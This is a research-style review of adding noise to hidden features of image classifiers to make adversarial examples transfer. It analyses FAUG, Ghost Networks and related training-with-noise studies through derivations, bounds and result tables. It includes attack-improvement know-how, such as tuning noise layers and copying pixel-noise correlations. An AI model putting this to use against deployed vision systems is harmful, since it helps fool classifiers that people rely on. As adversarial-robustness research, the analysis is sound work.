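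The right layer for a new surrogate is hard to guess, and a wrong guess can be worse than using no noise. Wang and colleagues chose layers and noise strengths by their average transfer rate to the victims, apparently on the same images as in the main table. A real attacker cannot tune on the victims, but could tune on a few other public networks and hope that the choice carries over. MI-FGSM ran at standard settings throughout, so the gains in the main table are those of a tuned attack over an untuned one.

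### What the noise does to clean accuracy

Before running any attacks, Wang and colleagues added noise to hidden layers and measured how well the networks classified clean images. In convolutional networks, noise reduced accuracy most at intermediate layers and only slightly at the shallowest and deepest ones.

The small effect at the deepest layers follows from the structure of the network. After its last stage, ResNet-50 averages each channel over 49 positions, which reduces the standard deviation of independent noise by a factor of seven, from 0.3 to about 0.04. The averages $h$ then enter a single linear layer with weights $W$, whose outputs become the label probabilities $p$. With $e_y$ for the vector that has a one at the true label and zeros elsewhere, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the averages is

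$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial h} = W^{\top}(p - e_y).$$

Noise at this depth can change the gradient only by changing $p$, and after the averaging it should change $p$ only slightly. FAUG at the end of the last stage should therefore behave much like MI-FGSM. On ResNet-50, transfer should return towards the no-noise average of 55.57%, which agrees with the decline that Wang and colleagues saw in the later layers.

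Noise added at an intermediate layer still passes through many nonlinear operations, and each can turn a disturbance into a different pattern of active and inactive units. This varies the gradients more but also damages the classification more, and the attack depends on a surrogate that still recognises the image. Pixel noise involves the same trade-off. A network's loss of accuracy is not enough to predict how well the attack will work. Noise at the first convolution and noise at the deepest layers both leave ResNet-50's accuracy nearly intact, but only noise at the first convolution clearly improves transfer.

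Wang and colleagues also varied the mean of the noise for ResNet-50. A nonzero mean reduced accuracy more than a larger standard deviation did, which they attribute to a shift in the whole feature distribution. This is unsurprising because each convolution filter adds up hundreds of inputs, so independent errors of either sign partly cancel, while a constant shift in all the inputs does not. Wang and colleagues set the mean to zero in every attack.

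### Strength and type of noise

Wang and colleagues tried seven noise strengths between 0.01 and 0.3 at the first convolution of ResNet-50. Transfer rose fairly steadily and was highest at 0.3, the strongest value they tried, so the optimum may lie beyond it. Transfer from Visformer-S peaked at 0.2 and then declined. In the supplement, transfer rose with noise strength for every surrogate except Visformer-S, and the best averages came at 0.8 for ViT-B/16 and 0.6 for Swin-B.

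Noise with σ = 0.8 in the middle of ViT-B/16 may be smaller, relative to the activations there, than noise with σ = 0.2 in the last stage of Visformer-S. Wang and colleagues do not report the size of the activations, which a reader would need to compare the two.

The noise-strength test also casts doubt on the small gain for ViT-B/16. It gives an average transfer rate of 52.74% for this surrogate at σ = 0.8, while the main table gives 47.94% for the same layer and strength. The higher figure would raise the gain over MI-FGSM from 2.75 points to 7.55, almost exactly the average for all eight surrogates. The lower figure has more support, since it agrees with the seven individual victim rates in the main table and appears again in the second depth sweep. If it is correct, noise improved transfer only slightly for the most widely used vision transformer of the group, and NI-FGSM, which adds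 no noise, came within a point of FAUG.

Wang and colleagues then replaced the Gaussian noise with uniform noise and with dropout, which sets a random share of the activations to zero. The average transfer rates in per cent were:

| Surrogate | No noise | Gaussian | Uniform | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 55.57 | 61.87 | 61.19 | 56.21 |
| Visformer-S | 63.79 | 70.80 | 70.39 | 66.09 |

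The FAUG paper describes the Gaussian and uniform noise as similar in strength, but it matches the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise to the maximum magnitude of the uniform noise. For ResNet-50, the Gaussian noise had a standard deviation of 0.3, while the uniform noise ranged from −0.3 to 0.3, which gives a standard deviation of 0.3/√3, or about 0.17. The uniform noise was therefore little more than half as strong, yet it did almost as well. Either the exact strength hardly matters in this range or uniform noise works slightly better at equal strength, and the test cannot distinguish the two.

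With ResNet-50, dropout at a rate of 0.3 improved on no noise by less than a point. The experiments used only this rate, so the result is little evidence about dropout in general. Dropout also differs from Gaussian noise in how it changes activations. It sets the values it drops to zero, so large values change most and values that are already zero don't change, while Gaussian noise changes large and zero values by the same typical amount.

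### Noise on top of stronger attacks

FAUG's noisy surrogate can also be used with attacks that already average gradients over several versions of the image. Wang and colleagues tested four of these: VMI-FGSM; its look-ahead version, VNI-FGSM; SI-NI-FGSM, which averages gradients over copies of the image at different brightness scales; and AMVI-FGSM, a later relative of variance tuning. Feature noise raised the average transfer rate for all 32 combinations of attack and surrogate, but the mean gain was only 1.98 points. The 5.57-point gain reported in the abstract is the largest of the 32, for VMI-FGSM on PiT-B.

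Feature noise improved VMI-FGSM and SI-NI-FGSM by an average of 2.6 points each, VNI-FGSM by 1.5 and AMVI-FGSM by 1.2. The same noise added 7.6 points to MI-FGSM. Much of the benefit of feature noise for a simple attack therefore seems to overlap with what these four attacks already gain by sampling around the image. The overlap was smallest for PiT-B and Visformer-S, but with ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, three of the four attacks improved by less than half a point.

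Combining surrogates gave a different result. Wang and colleagues attacked four networks at once by averaging their label scores before the softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities. They then repeated the attack with noise in each network:

| Networks attacked together | Victims | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four convolutional networks | Visformer-S and three transformers | 62.25 | 73.88 |
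| Visformer-S and three transformers | Four convolutional networks | 77.43 | 86.95 |
| ResNet-50, VGG-19, PiT-B, Visformer-S | DenseNet-121, ResNeXt-50, ViT-B/16, Swin-B | 79.48 | 85.25 |

Noise added 11.6 points to the transfer rate to the four convolutional victims when four surrogates were attacked together, compared with an average of 9.2 points when each surrogate was used alone. One might expect a smaller gain with the ensemble, because an image that must fool four networks has less room to overfit any one of them. Noise therefore appears to provide a benefit that a variety of surrogates does not, whereas sampling around the image provides much of that benefit. This inference rests on a single set of models, and the ensemble attack also started from a higher base, 62.25% without noise.

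Each ensemble in the table was tested on the four models left out of it. For the ensemble of transformers, those victims were four convolutional models, which were also easier to fool in the main table. Wang and colleagues interpret the table as showing that this ensemble transfers best, but comparing the ensembles would require testing them all on the same victims.

FAUG helped less against defences. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, its success rate averaged 58.99% against seven defences, compared with 56.91% for MI-FGSM. FAUG raised the rate from 43.9% to 48.0% on a version of Inception v3 trained on adversarial images, and from 32.7% to 38.4% on one of the defences from the NIPS 2017 competition. MI-FGSM already succeeded more than 95% of the time against JPEG compression and against NRP, a network designed to clean the image, so there was little room for improvement. TI-FGSM did slightly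 better than FAUG against an Inception-ResNet trained with adversarial images from several networks, at 31.6% compared with 29.4%. Adding feature noise to the four stronger attacks raised their average success rates against the defences by 0.4 to 2.7 points.

### Does feature noise beat pixel noise?

Wang and colleagues argue that changing the input does not account for the differences between models, and that adding noise to the features produces more varied gradients. To support this, they use cosine similarity to measure how much each kind of change alters the network's label scores. The scores for a clean image and a transformed copy had an average similarity of 0.9145 (standard deviation 0.044). The scores for a clean image with and without feature noise had an average similarity of 0.8971 (standard deviation 0.0598).

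As angles, these averages correspond to about 24 and 26 degrees. The difference is small compared with the spread between images, and it depends on the chosen settings, since stronger noise or a harsher transformation would lower the corresponding average. Wang and colleagues do not say which transformation they applied, so the comparison cannot show that disturbing features is better than disturbing pixels with equal strength.

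A larger change in the scores also doesn't imply better transfer. Noise that ruins the classification would produce a very low similarity and a useless gradient. The depth sweep includes layers where noise reduces transfer, but Wang and colleagues do not report the similarity at those layers. They also measure the network's output, while the argument about overfitting concerns the gradient. Measuring how closely the surrogate's gradient aligns with the victim's, as Wu and colleagues did for pixel noise, would test that argument more directly.

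The FAUG experiments lack a simple control that adds Gaussian noise to the pixels instead of the features, with one draw per step, and runs MI-FGSM as before. The five baselines in the main table differ from FAUG in other ways, and some probably lacked momentum. A fair control would also have to define equal noise, since a σ of 0.3 on activations and a σ of 0.3 on pixels are unrelated quantities. One could adjust the pixel noise until it changes the label scores as much as the feature noise does, or tune both for the best transfer on separate networks.

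The control is especially relevant for ResNet-50 and ResNeXt-50, where the best injection layer is the first convolution. A convolution is a linear operation, so up to that point the network computes $F_l(x) = Ax$ for a fixed matrix $A$. Write $K(a)$ for the loss as a function of the activations $a$ at that layer. If the noise enters directly after the convolution, the two gradients are

$$\underbrace{A^{\top}\nabla K(Ax + A\xi)}_{\text{pixel noise } \xi} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \underbrace{A^{\top}\nabla K(Ax + \eta)}_{\text{feature noise } \eta}.$$

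The factor $A^{\top}$ is constant, so neither kind of noise can change it, and the expressions differ only in the disturbance inside $K$. Pixel noise passes through the filters first, so the disturbances it causes in the 64 channels are correlated. Feature noise disturbs every channel and position independently, so it can create disturbances that no change to the pixels could. Any advantage of feature noise at this layer must come from this difference or from a better-chosen noise strength. Wang and colleagues say that noise in a shallow layer resembles input augmentation. They consider it more efficient because it affects all the channels, but they do not test this.

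Their results do include one attack based on pixel noise, VMI-FGSM, which transferred better than FAUG from all eight surrogates. It averaged 65.9% against FAUG's 60.0%, and its smallest lead was 1.3 points, on ViT-B/16. VMI-FGSM also used more computation. Torchattacks samples five neighbours per step by default, whereas Wang and He sampled 20. With the default, VMI-FGSM would compute six gradients per step and 60 per image, compared with ten per image for FAUG. An attacker limited to ten gradients gets a useful improvement from feature noise with almost no extra computation. An attacker who can compute 60 could use VMI-FGSM, or FAUG with the gradient averaged over six draws of noise at each step, but Wang and colleagues did not test the second option.

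## Whether noise added deeper is less bounded

Adding noise to a layer's features can push its activations outside the range that allowed inputs can produce. If noise in deeper layers pushes them further outside that range, this might explain why transfer rates change with the layer where noise is added. But depth alone doesn't determine how far the noise pushes them.

### The limit that the pixel budget sets

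A function is Lipschitz if its output never moves by more than a fixed multiple of the distance its input moves. The smallest such multiple is its Lipschitz constant. For the front part of the surrogate, $F_l$, measure both distances by the largest change to any single value, as the pixel budget does, and call the constant $K_l$. Every image $x'$ within the budget then satisfies

$$\|F_l(x') - F_l(x)\|_\infty \;\le\; K_l\,\|x'-x\|_\infty \;\le\; K_l\,\epsilon .$$

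If the layers have constants $k_1, \dots, k_l$, then $K_l$ is at most their product. ReLU and max-pooling each have a constant of 1. A convolution's constant is the largest sum of absolute weights in any one filter.

Noise η added at layer $l$ satisfies no such inequality, because its size depends only on σ. At the first attack step, the current image is still clean, so a single entry of η larger than $K_l\epsilon$ guarantees that the disturbed activations lie outside the reachable features. At later steps, the current features may already have moved by up to $K_l\epsilon$, so only an entry larger than $2K_l\epsilon$ guarantees this.

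But noise below $K_l\epsilon$ can still produce activations that no permitted image produces. Each filter in ResNet-50's first convolution has 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 weights. To push one output to the limit, an attacker must move all 147 pixel values by the full ε, each in the direction given by the sign of its weight. If the weights were equal in size and the directions random, the output would typically change by 1/√147 of the limit, or about 8%. The required directions also differ between filters at the same pixels, so no image can push every output to its limit at once.

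Some pixel changes do not alter the features at all. *Approximate Nullspace Augmented Finetuning for Robust Vision Transformers* (2024) explains that in most vision transformers, the layer that turns patches into tokens has fewer outputs than inputs, so certain pixel patterns cancel out. The paper uses this to make one photograph look like another to a person, while the network still gives it the original label with roughly the same confidence. ViT-B/16 is a borderline case because each patch contains 768 pixel values and each token contains 768 numbers.

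One can calculate the reachable range of a linear model exactly. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) does this for a text classifier, assuming an attacker can shift every number in the input by up to δ. The classifier processes its input in sequence, and each step multiplies the width of the range by a fixed gain before adding the next disturbance. The effect of earlier disturbances therefore grows if the gain is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. The reachable range can also widen or narrow from layer to layer in an image classifier.

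### A hypothesis about transfer

No published experiment appears to have tested whether deeper noise improves transfer from vision transformers because it is less bounded, so the idea is best treated as a hypothesis. Shukla (2023), in *Generating Adversarial Attacks in the Latent Space*, used a generative network to perturb features directly and argues that such perturbations need not stay within the bounded margin that pixel attacks require. This argument concerns which constraints to impose on an attack. It doesn't cover random noise and implies nothing about depth or transfer.

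An attacker can also limit changes to hidden activations directly. *Adversarial Attacks to Latent Representations of Distributed Neural Networks in Split Computing* (2023) considers a network divided between a mobile device and a nearby server. Its attacker alters the activations that pass between the two, and the paper caps those changes with a norm, as it does for pixels. Depth therefore doesn't make a disturbance unbounded, though feature noise lacks the limit that a pixel budget indirectly places on activations.

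Having no limit at all also seems to matter little, since Wang and colleagues got almost the same transfer from bounded uniform noise.

### A worked example

Deeper noise is less bounded in an example network that takes one pixel value and has two layers, the first multiplying its input by 2 and the second by 0.5. If the pixel can change by at most ε = 0.06, close to the usual 16/255, the first layer's output can change by at most 0.12 and the second's by at most 0.06. Gaussian feature noise with σ = 0.3 exceeds the first limit in about 69% of draws and the second in about 84%.

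Now raise the second gain to 3. The limit at the second layer becomes 2 × 3 × 0.06 = 0.36, and the same noise exceeds it in only about 23% of draws:

| Gains | Injection layer | Most that pixels can do | Draws of noise beyond that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, then 0.5 | first | 0.12 | 69% |
| 2, then 0.5 | second | 0.06 | 84% |
| 2, then 3 | first | 0.12 | 69% |
| 2, then 3 | second | 0.36 | 23% |

The share depends on the ratio $\sigma/(K_l\epsilon)$, which compares the noise strength with the largest change a pixel perturbation can cause at that layer. If an attacker keeps the ratio at 2.5, the share is 69% at every layer. At the second layer, this would require σ = 0.15 for a gain of 0.5 and σ = 0.9 for a gain of 3. Mixing the noisy activations with clean ones, as some attacks do, lowers the ratio.

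Gaussian noise with σ = 0.06 on the pixel exceeds the budget in about 32% of draws. Each layer multiplies the noise and the limit by the same gain, so their ratio stays constant whatever the gains. In this example, pixel noise therefore also takes the activations beyond what the budget allows in about 32% of draws at both layers.

Some defences that add noise to hidden layers vary its strength with depth. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (2021) describes two of them. Random Self-Ensemble uses σ = 0.2 before the first convolution and 0.1 before every other one, and Parametric Noise Injection learns a separate scale for each layer during training. Wang and colleagues used one σ for all layers of a surrogate in their depth sweep, so the ratio could vary.

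### Directions that pixels cannot produce

When a layer has more activations than the input has values, the direction of the noise can also make it impossible to reproduce by changing the image. ResNet-50's input has 150,528 values, and its first convolution has 802,816 outputs. The outputs that images can produce lie in a space of at most 150,528 dimensions, and independent noise has zero probability of lying exactly in that space. On average, at least 81% of the noise's squared length lies outside it, however small σ is.

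The same calculation works at later layers, because ResNet-50 is linear within small regions of pixel space. The end of the first stage also has 802,816 activations, so at least 81% of the noise there lies in directions that no small pixel change can produce. The minimum falls to 62.5% after the second stage, which has 401,408 activations, and to 25% after the third. After the last stage, there are fewer activations than pixel values, so the minimum is zero. By this measure, the early layers have the largest minimum share of unreachable noise, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis suggests. But these are only minimums, and the network may make many more directions unreachable.

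*The Feasibility and Inevitability of Stealth Attacks* (2021) addresses a similar problem for attacks that alter the network itself. Its algorithms assume that images can produce every point on certain spheres in feature space, which the paper acknowledges may appear restrictive. Its solution is to project the features onto fewer dimensions, chosen so that images can produce the relevant points.

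### What unreachable noise does to the gradient

Suppose the layers after $l$ have a combined gain of $M_l$. In the two-layer example, the total gain from pixel to output is $G = K_l M_l$, wherever the noise enters. Feature noise reaches the output with a standard deviation of $M_l\sigma$, while pixels can move the output by at most $G\epsilon$. The ratio of the two is

$$\frac{M_l\,\sigma}{G\,\epsilon} = \frac{\sigma}{K_l\,\epsilon},$$

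which is the ratio from the worked example. In a chain of multiplications, distance from the reachable features and amplification by the remaining layers are therefore one quantity measured at different places.

In a real network, noise that takes the features further from anything an image could produce does not necessarily change the output more, because later layers respond strongly to some directions and not to others. The averaging after ResNet-50's last stage removes most independent noise, however far it takes the features. Weaker noise in a direction that the remaining layers amplify could change the output more.

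Neither quantity is enough to change the attack. In the two-layer example, the gradient with respect to the pixel is $G$ for every draw of the noise, so the attacker takes the same steps with or without it. The noise can affect the attack only if the later layers are nonlinear.

Suppose a ReLU follows the first layer and its input is 0.2 on the clean image. Pixel changes within the budget can move this input only between 0.08 and 0.32, so the unit stays on. Feature noise with σ = 0.3 switches it off in about 25% of draws, and no gradient then flows through it. In those draws, the attacker computes a gradient that the undisturbed surrogate would not give for any image within the budget.

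This could make the attack less dependent on the surrogate's exact pattern of active units, but too much noise destroys the pattern. At σ = 0.3, a unit with input 0.2 is on in 75% of draws and one with input −0.2 in 25%, so the average gradient still distinguishes them. At σ = 3, the figures are 53% and 47%, so the gradient gives the attack little information about which units the image activates.

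Noise added at a deeper layer also smooths less of the surrogate, because feature noise doesn't change what the layers before it contribute to the gradient. As the injection layer moves deeper, any surrogate-specific detail can survive in more of these layers. Deep noise could therefore produce features further beyond the reach of input noise and still do less to reduce overfitting.

*Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) adds noise to hidden features as a defense, to confuse attackers who learn from a victim model's outputs. Its analysis assumes that the average prediction with small noise equals the prediction without it. This holds exactly if the later layers are linear, and roughly if they are nearly linear over the range of the noise. Noise this small suits a defender because it preserves accuracy, but a transfer attacker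 needs somewhat stronger noise, because noise that leaves the later layers effectively linear barely changes the gradient.

### Residual connections and layer normalisation

*VEAttack* (2025), a paper on attacking the image encoders of vision-language models, writes a transformer layer with its residual connection in simplified form as

$$T_{l+1} = T_l + \mathrm{Attention}(T_l),$$

where $T_l$ contains all the tokens. If the attention part has Lipschitz constant $k$, the constant of the whole layer is at most $1+k$. The factors in the product bound are therefore never below 1, and the bound on what pixels can do never shrinks with depth. The true range can still shrink, if the attention part cancels some of its input.

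The bound soon becomes too loose to be useful. *VEAttack* reports a norm of 1.23 for one of the matrices in the attention part of an image encoder's last layer. If twelve attention parts each had a constant of 1.23, the product bound would be 2.23¹², or about 15,000. With ε = 0.06, pixels could in principle move an activation by about 900, and hardly any noise would exceed that. One matrix from one layer does not establish the constants of a whole network, but the calculation shows how loose a product bound can be for a deep transformer. Attention also has no single constant that covers all possible inputs, because it computes its weights from the tokens, though a finite constant still exists for the images within the budget.

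Experiments suggest that small changes to pixels can have large effects deep inside vision transformers. *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (2025) tested a defence that neutralises the effects of an attack in chosen layers. Neutralising the first layer alone restored high accuracy. When the defence started at the last layer and was extended backwards, accuracy stayed near zero until it also covered early layers, and improved greatly only once it covered layers 3 to 11. Later layers thus pass on the changes that pixels cause in early layers, and the displacement at depth is large enough to ruin the classification. This makes it less likely that moderate noise added to a deep layer displaces its features far more than any change to the pixels could.

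Residual connections also carry a copy of the noise around each layer without shrinking it. In a plain chain with a gain of 0.5 per layer, ten layers would reduce the noise to about a thousandth of its size. The gradient can take the same route backwards, so some of it still gets through even if the noise disrupts an attention module.

How much the noise counts after layer normalisation depends on the token's own spread. If a token's values have spread $s$, independent noise raises the spread to about $\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2}$, and the noise makes up a share

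$$\frac{\sigma^2}{s^2+\sigma^2}$$

of the variance after normalisation. FAUG's chosen strength for ViT-B/16 was σ = 0.8. That would give noise 39% of the variance if $s$ is 1, and 4% if $s$ is 4. If the spread grows from block to block, a fixed σ disturbs deeper blocks less.

Normalisation also limits the size of the disturbance. Before the learned scale and shift, a normalised token of 768 numbers has a length of at most √768, or about 28, however strong the noise was. The token can still point in a direction that no permitted image produces. Noise added directly after normalisation, however, almost always gives the token a mean and spread that normalisation could never produce, at any depth in the network.

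In the backward pass, the larger spread shrinks the gradient, most of all for the tokens with the smallest spread. This changes how the attack weights different patches. MI-FGSM's gradient normalisation would cancel the shrinkage if it were equal for every token. The cap also applies only as noise enters each part. The residual connections carry a copy of the noise at full size until the final normalisation before the label scores.

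### Evidence from training with noise

Two studies have compared noise at different depths while training networks to resist attacks. They don't measure transfer rates, but they are relevant to whether deep noise resembles the effects of changing pixels. Training on noise that resembles those effects should prepare a network for attacks better than training on noise that no image could produce.

In *Training Robust Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Noise Propagation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 with noise in its hidden layers. The noise at each layer follows the gradient that raises the loss, rather than a random direction, and has the same overall size whatever the scale of the layer's activations. They then attacked the trained networks with FGSM at a budget of 8/255. When they added noise to only one layer, the network was less robust the deeper that layer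 was. Adding noise to the first four layers together worked best, and adding it to deeper layers as well made the network less robust.

This would be expected if deeper noise were less bounded, but also if it were not, because when noise is added in a shallow layer, more of the later layers learn to tolerate disturbances. One result fits neither explanation well. When Liu and colleagues always added noise to the seventh layer and varied a second, deeper layer, the best choice was the thirteenth and deepest convolutional layer. They attribute their results with pairs of layers to the strong contribution of shallow layers, which does not explain why the deepest layer was the best second choice.

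They also give a theorem that bounds the change in the output by a sum with one term for each noisy layer. The term for noise $\epsilon_1$ at the first layer is $\|W_L\cdots W_1\epsilon_1\|$, where the $W_i$ are the weight matrices, and the term for the last layer is $\|W_L\epsilon_L\|$. They conclude that noise in shallow layers can influence the output more because it passes through more matrices. That follows only if the extra matrices amplify the noise, and an extra layer with a gain of 0.5, as in the worked example, weakens it.

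The printed bound is also false in general. A network that passes $x$ and $-x$ through two ReLUs and adds the results computes $|x|$. Moving $x$ from 1 to 1.1 changes the output by 0.1, but the product of the two weight matrices is zero, so the theorem would allow no change. Multiplying the norms of the matrices, instead of taking the norm of their product, corrects the bound and shows explicitly how it depends on each layer's gain.

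It is uncertain how far these results apply to random noise. Liu and colleagues also trained a VGG-16 with Gaussian noise on the input and tested it on corrupted images. Its corruption error was 117.2, on a scale where an ordinary network scores 100. The network trained with their adversarial noise scored 75.7.

In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) trained a small network with three convolutional and three fully connected layers on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. They then added random Gaussian noise at one layer, froze the weights up to that layer and retrained the rest on clean images. The noise had the same variance per activation at every layer. In every test, noise worked best in one of the convolutional layers and did worse in the fully connected layers.

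The freezing makes the depth comparison hard to interpret. Five layers can adapt to noise at layer 1, but only the last layer can adapt to noise at layer 5. Deep noise might do badly only because few layers are left to train.

Preble and colleagues also varied the shape of the noise, and those results are more informative. One version was independent for every activation, like FAUG's. Another matched the variance of each activation to how much an attack on the pixels moves it. The third also matched the correlations between activations, so it mostly disturbed the features in the directions in which pixel changes move them. These are the accuracies, in per cent, against AutoPGD, a strong gradient attack, with a pixel budget of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1:

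| Shape of the noise | Noise at layer 1 | Noise at layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 50 | 26 |
| Matched variances | 56 | 37 |
| Matched variances and correlations | 49 | 54 |

Moving independent noise one layer deeper halved the accuracy, while noise with matched correlations became slightly more effective. The total variance was equal throughout, so strength cannot explain the difference between independent and matched noise at layer 2. Keeping noise to directions that pixel changes can produce seems to matter more at the second layer than at the first, where matching the correlations did not help. This is the best evidence that independent noise resembles the effect of a pixel change less when added deeper, though it covers only two layers of one small network.

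Preble and colleagues also derived the correlations without an attack, from how ordinary Gaussian noise on the pixels changes the hidden activations. Against AutoPGD at a budget of 0.04, this version reached 69% accuracy, compared with 72% for correlations taken from the attack itself. At a budget of 0.18, it reached 33%, compared with 25%. An attacker could shape feature noise in the same way, by passing pixel noise through the surrogate and copying the resulting correlations at the injection layer.

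The best layer and noise strength also depended on the change to the image. Layers 1 and 2 were best against AutoPGD, and layer 3 was best against motion blur, with layer 2 equal or slightly behind. Reducing the variance from 2.0 to 0.5 raised accuracy from 64% to 70% against moderate motion blur, whereas it lowered accuracy from 55% to 45% against AutoPGD at a budget of 0.1. Preble and colleagues repeated their main test with a small vision transformer, but they added noise only after its first block, so they did not measure the effect of depth in transformers.

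*NoisyNN* (2023) reports the opposite trend with depth. It disturbs the features of vision transformers to improve their accuracy on ordinary images, and accuracy rose as the disturbance moved deeper. The disturbance is a linear transformation of the features, not a set of independent random values, so the result is little evidence about Gaussian noise. It does show that the best depth depends on the kind of disturbance and its purpose.

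### What the measured depth curves allow

FAUG's depth sweep shows no steady rise or fall in transfer as noise is added deeper. This is clearest in ResNet-50, whose best and worst layers are adjacent. If noise were less bounded at every deeper layer, and this had a consistent effect, transfer at a fixed σ would change in one direction with depth, rising if unreachable activations helped the attack and falling if they spoiled the gradient.

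Relative strength could account for that jump. Between the first convolution and the end of max-pooling, the standard network has a batch normalisation layer, which multiplies each channel by a fixed gain, as in the worked example. The number of unreachable directions could also explain the jump. There are only 200,704 activations after max-pooling, so the minimum share of noise in unreachable directions drops from 81% to 25%. It returns to 81% at the end of the first stage, then declines. Transfer from ResNet-50 also drops at max-pooling, recovers and declines. But the count does not take σ into account, and it cannot explain why noise after max-pooling is worse than no noise.

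A looser version of the hypothesis is that transfer peaks at some moderate value of $\sigma/(K_l\epsilon)$. Since $K_l$ can rise and fall from layer to layer, this version could fit almost any depth curve, so testing it requires measuring each layer's scale. One could run plain MI-FGSM, record how far the finished images move the activations at each layer, and set σ to the same multiple of that distance everywhere. If the depth curves then became flat, relative strength would explain most of what the sweep found. If transfer still rose or fell with depth, something else would have to be the cause, such as the direction of the noise or the amount of network left to smooth. Preble and colleagues propose a similar test for defence, asking whether noise works best in the layers where attacks move the activations most.

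## Dropping, scaling, mixing and permuting features

An attacker who adds Gaussian noise may have to tune its strength for every layer. Random changes that scale with the features avoid this. If the attacker multiplies an activation $a$ by a random factor with mean 1 and standard deviation $s$, the typical change is $s|a|$. Attackers can also mix features with stored ones or move them to other positions, which changes each activation by no more than the difference between two values that the network has already computed.

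### Ghost Networks

Li, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Transferable Adversarial Examples via Ghost Networks*, multiply features by random factors throughout the surrogate. They call each randomly altered version of the surrogate a ghost network. For Inception v3 and v4, which have no residual connections, they use dropout. If $f_l$ is the function that computes layer $l+1$ from layer $l$, and Λ is the share of activations to drop, then

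$$x_{l+1} = f_l\!\left(\frac{r_l \odot x_l}{1-\Lambda}\right), \qquad r_l \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}(1-\Lambda).$$

Dividing by 1 − Λ keeps the average input to the next layer the same. For residual networks, they instead scale the residual connection, also called the skip connection:

$$x_{l+1} = \lambda_l\, x_l + F_l(x_l), \qquad \lambda_l \sim U[1-\Lambda,\, 1+\Lambda].$$

A single random number scales the whole skip path, which changes the balance between a block's input and what the block adds to it. Applying the formula repeatedly from layer $l$ to a later layer $L$ gives

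$$x_L = \Big(\prod_{i=l}^{L-1}\lambda_i\Big)x_l + \sum_{i=l}^{L-1}\Big(\prod_{j=i+1}^{L-1}\lambda_j\Big)F_i(x_i),$$

so small changes at each block multiply, and they multiply in the gradient too. The product of $n$ independent factors has mean 1 and standard deviation $\sqrt{(1+\Lambda^2/3)^n-1}$. Li and colleagues chose Λ for each network so that accuracy on clean images fell by about 10%. For their three ResNets, the formula gives these values:

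| Network | Residual blocks | Chosen Λ | Standard deviation of the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 16 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| ResNet-101 | 33 | 0.16 | 0.57 |
| ResNet-152 | 50 | 0.12 | 0.52 |

The deepest network tolerates only about half as much scaling per block as the shallowest, but the accumulated change is almost the same in all three. The dropout rates are much smaller, 0.006 for Inception v3 and 0.012 for Inception v4. Even at 0.006, a path through 40 layers has nothing dropped only 79% of the time. Li and colleagues also tried switching on only a network's existing dropout layers, but this did not help transfer.

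The attacker draws a new ghost network at every iteration, so the attack needs one gradient per step, like FAUG. Li and colleagues compared this with other ways of using ghost networks. These are the transfer rates in per cent for MI-FGSM with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 8/255:

| Networks attacked | Relative cost | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| The unaltered surrogate | 1 | 29.4 |
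| One ghost network, kept throughout | 1 | 17.4 |
| Ten ghost networks, one per step | 1 | 39.4 |
| The same ten ghost networks at every step | 10 | 44.5 |
| Ten new ghost networks at every step | 10 | 50.6 |

A single ghost network is a much worse surrogate than the original. Altering the features therefore helps only if the alteration varies, which supports the idea that noise works by cancelling the parts of the gradient specific to the surrogate. When each step used a new ghost network, skip scaling added 6.8 to 10.0 points for the four residual surrogates, and dropout added about 4 for the two Inception networks. Li and colleagues did not report both methods on the same network, so the difference may come from the architectures.

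### A later test on targeted attacks

Random skip scaling also helps with targeted attacks. Qin and colleagues reimplemented it while testing RAP, their search for the worst nearby image. Their baseline combined MI-FGSM with random resizing and translation, and ran for 400 iterations at a budget of 16/255. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the targeted transfer rates in per cent were:

| Added to the baseline | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | Inception v3 |
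|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.9 | 62.8 | 10.9 |
| Ten random resizings per step | 76.9 | 66.9 | 11.2 |
| Variance tuning | 82.5 | 71.9 | 21.6 |
| Ghost Networks | 85.9 | 80.7 | 24.9 |
| RAP with a late start | 88.5 | 81.5 | 33.2 |
| Ghost Networks and RAP | 89.6 | 87.7 | 49.7 |

Ghost Networks beat variance tuning on all three victim models while computing only one gradient per step. They came close to RAP on DenseNet-121 and VGG-16 while computing a seventh as many gradients. Averaging over ten random resizings took ten times as much computation as the baseline and gained at most 4.1 points.

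On Inception v3, the hardest model to fool, the combined gain of 38.8 points was slightly larger than the sum of the two separate gains (14.0 and 22.3). By contrast, FAUG's noise had added little to attacks that already sampled around the image, so how much the gains from feature changes and pixel changes overlap evidently depends on the attacks.

### The interaction account

*Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proposes that Ghost Networks and many other attacks work because they reduce interactions between parts of the perturbation. If changing either of two image regions alone raises the surrogate's loss by 1, and changing both raises it by 5, the interaction between them is 5 − 1 − 1 = 3.

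With more than two regions, write $v(S)$ for the rise in loss when the attacker applies only the part of the perturbation in a set of regions $S$. The interaction between regions $a$ and $b$ is an average over sets of the other regions:

$$I_{ab} = \mathbb{E}_S\big[v(S\cup\{a,b\}) - v(S\cup\{a\}) - v(S\cup\{b\}) + v(S)\big].$$

To second order, the sum of all interactions is $\delta^{\top}H\delta$, where δ is the perturbation and $H$ contains the second derivatives of the loss at the clean image. When interactions are large, the loss therefore curves strongly upwards along the perturbation. Zhang, Wang and colleagues prove that multi-step attacks favour such directions more than single-step attacks do, which fits the poor transfer of I-FGSM.

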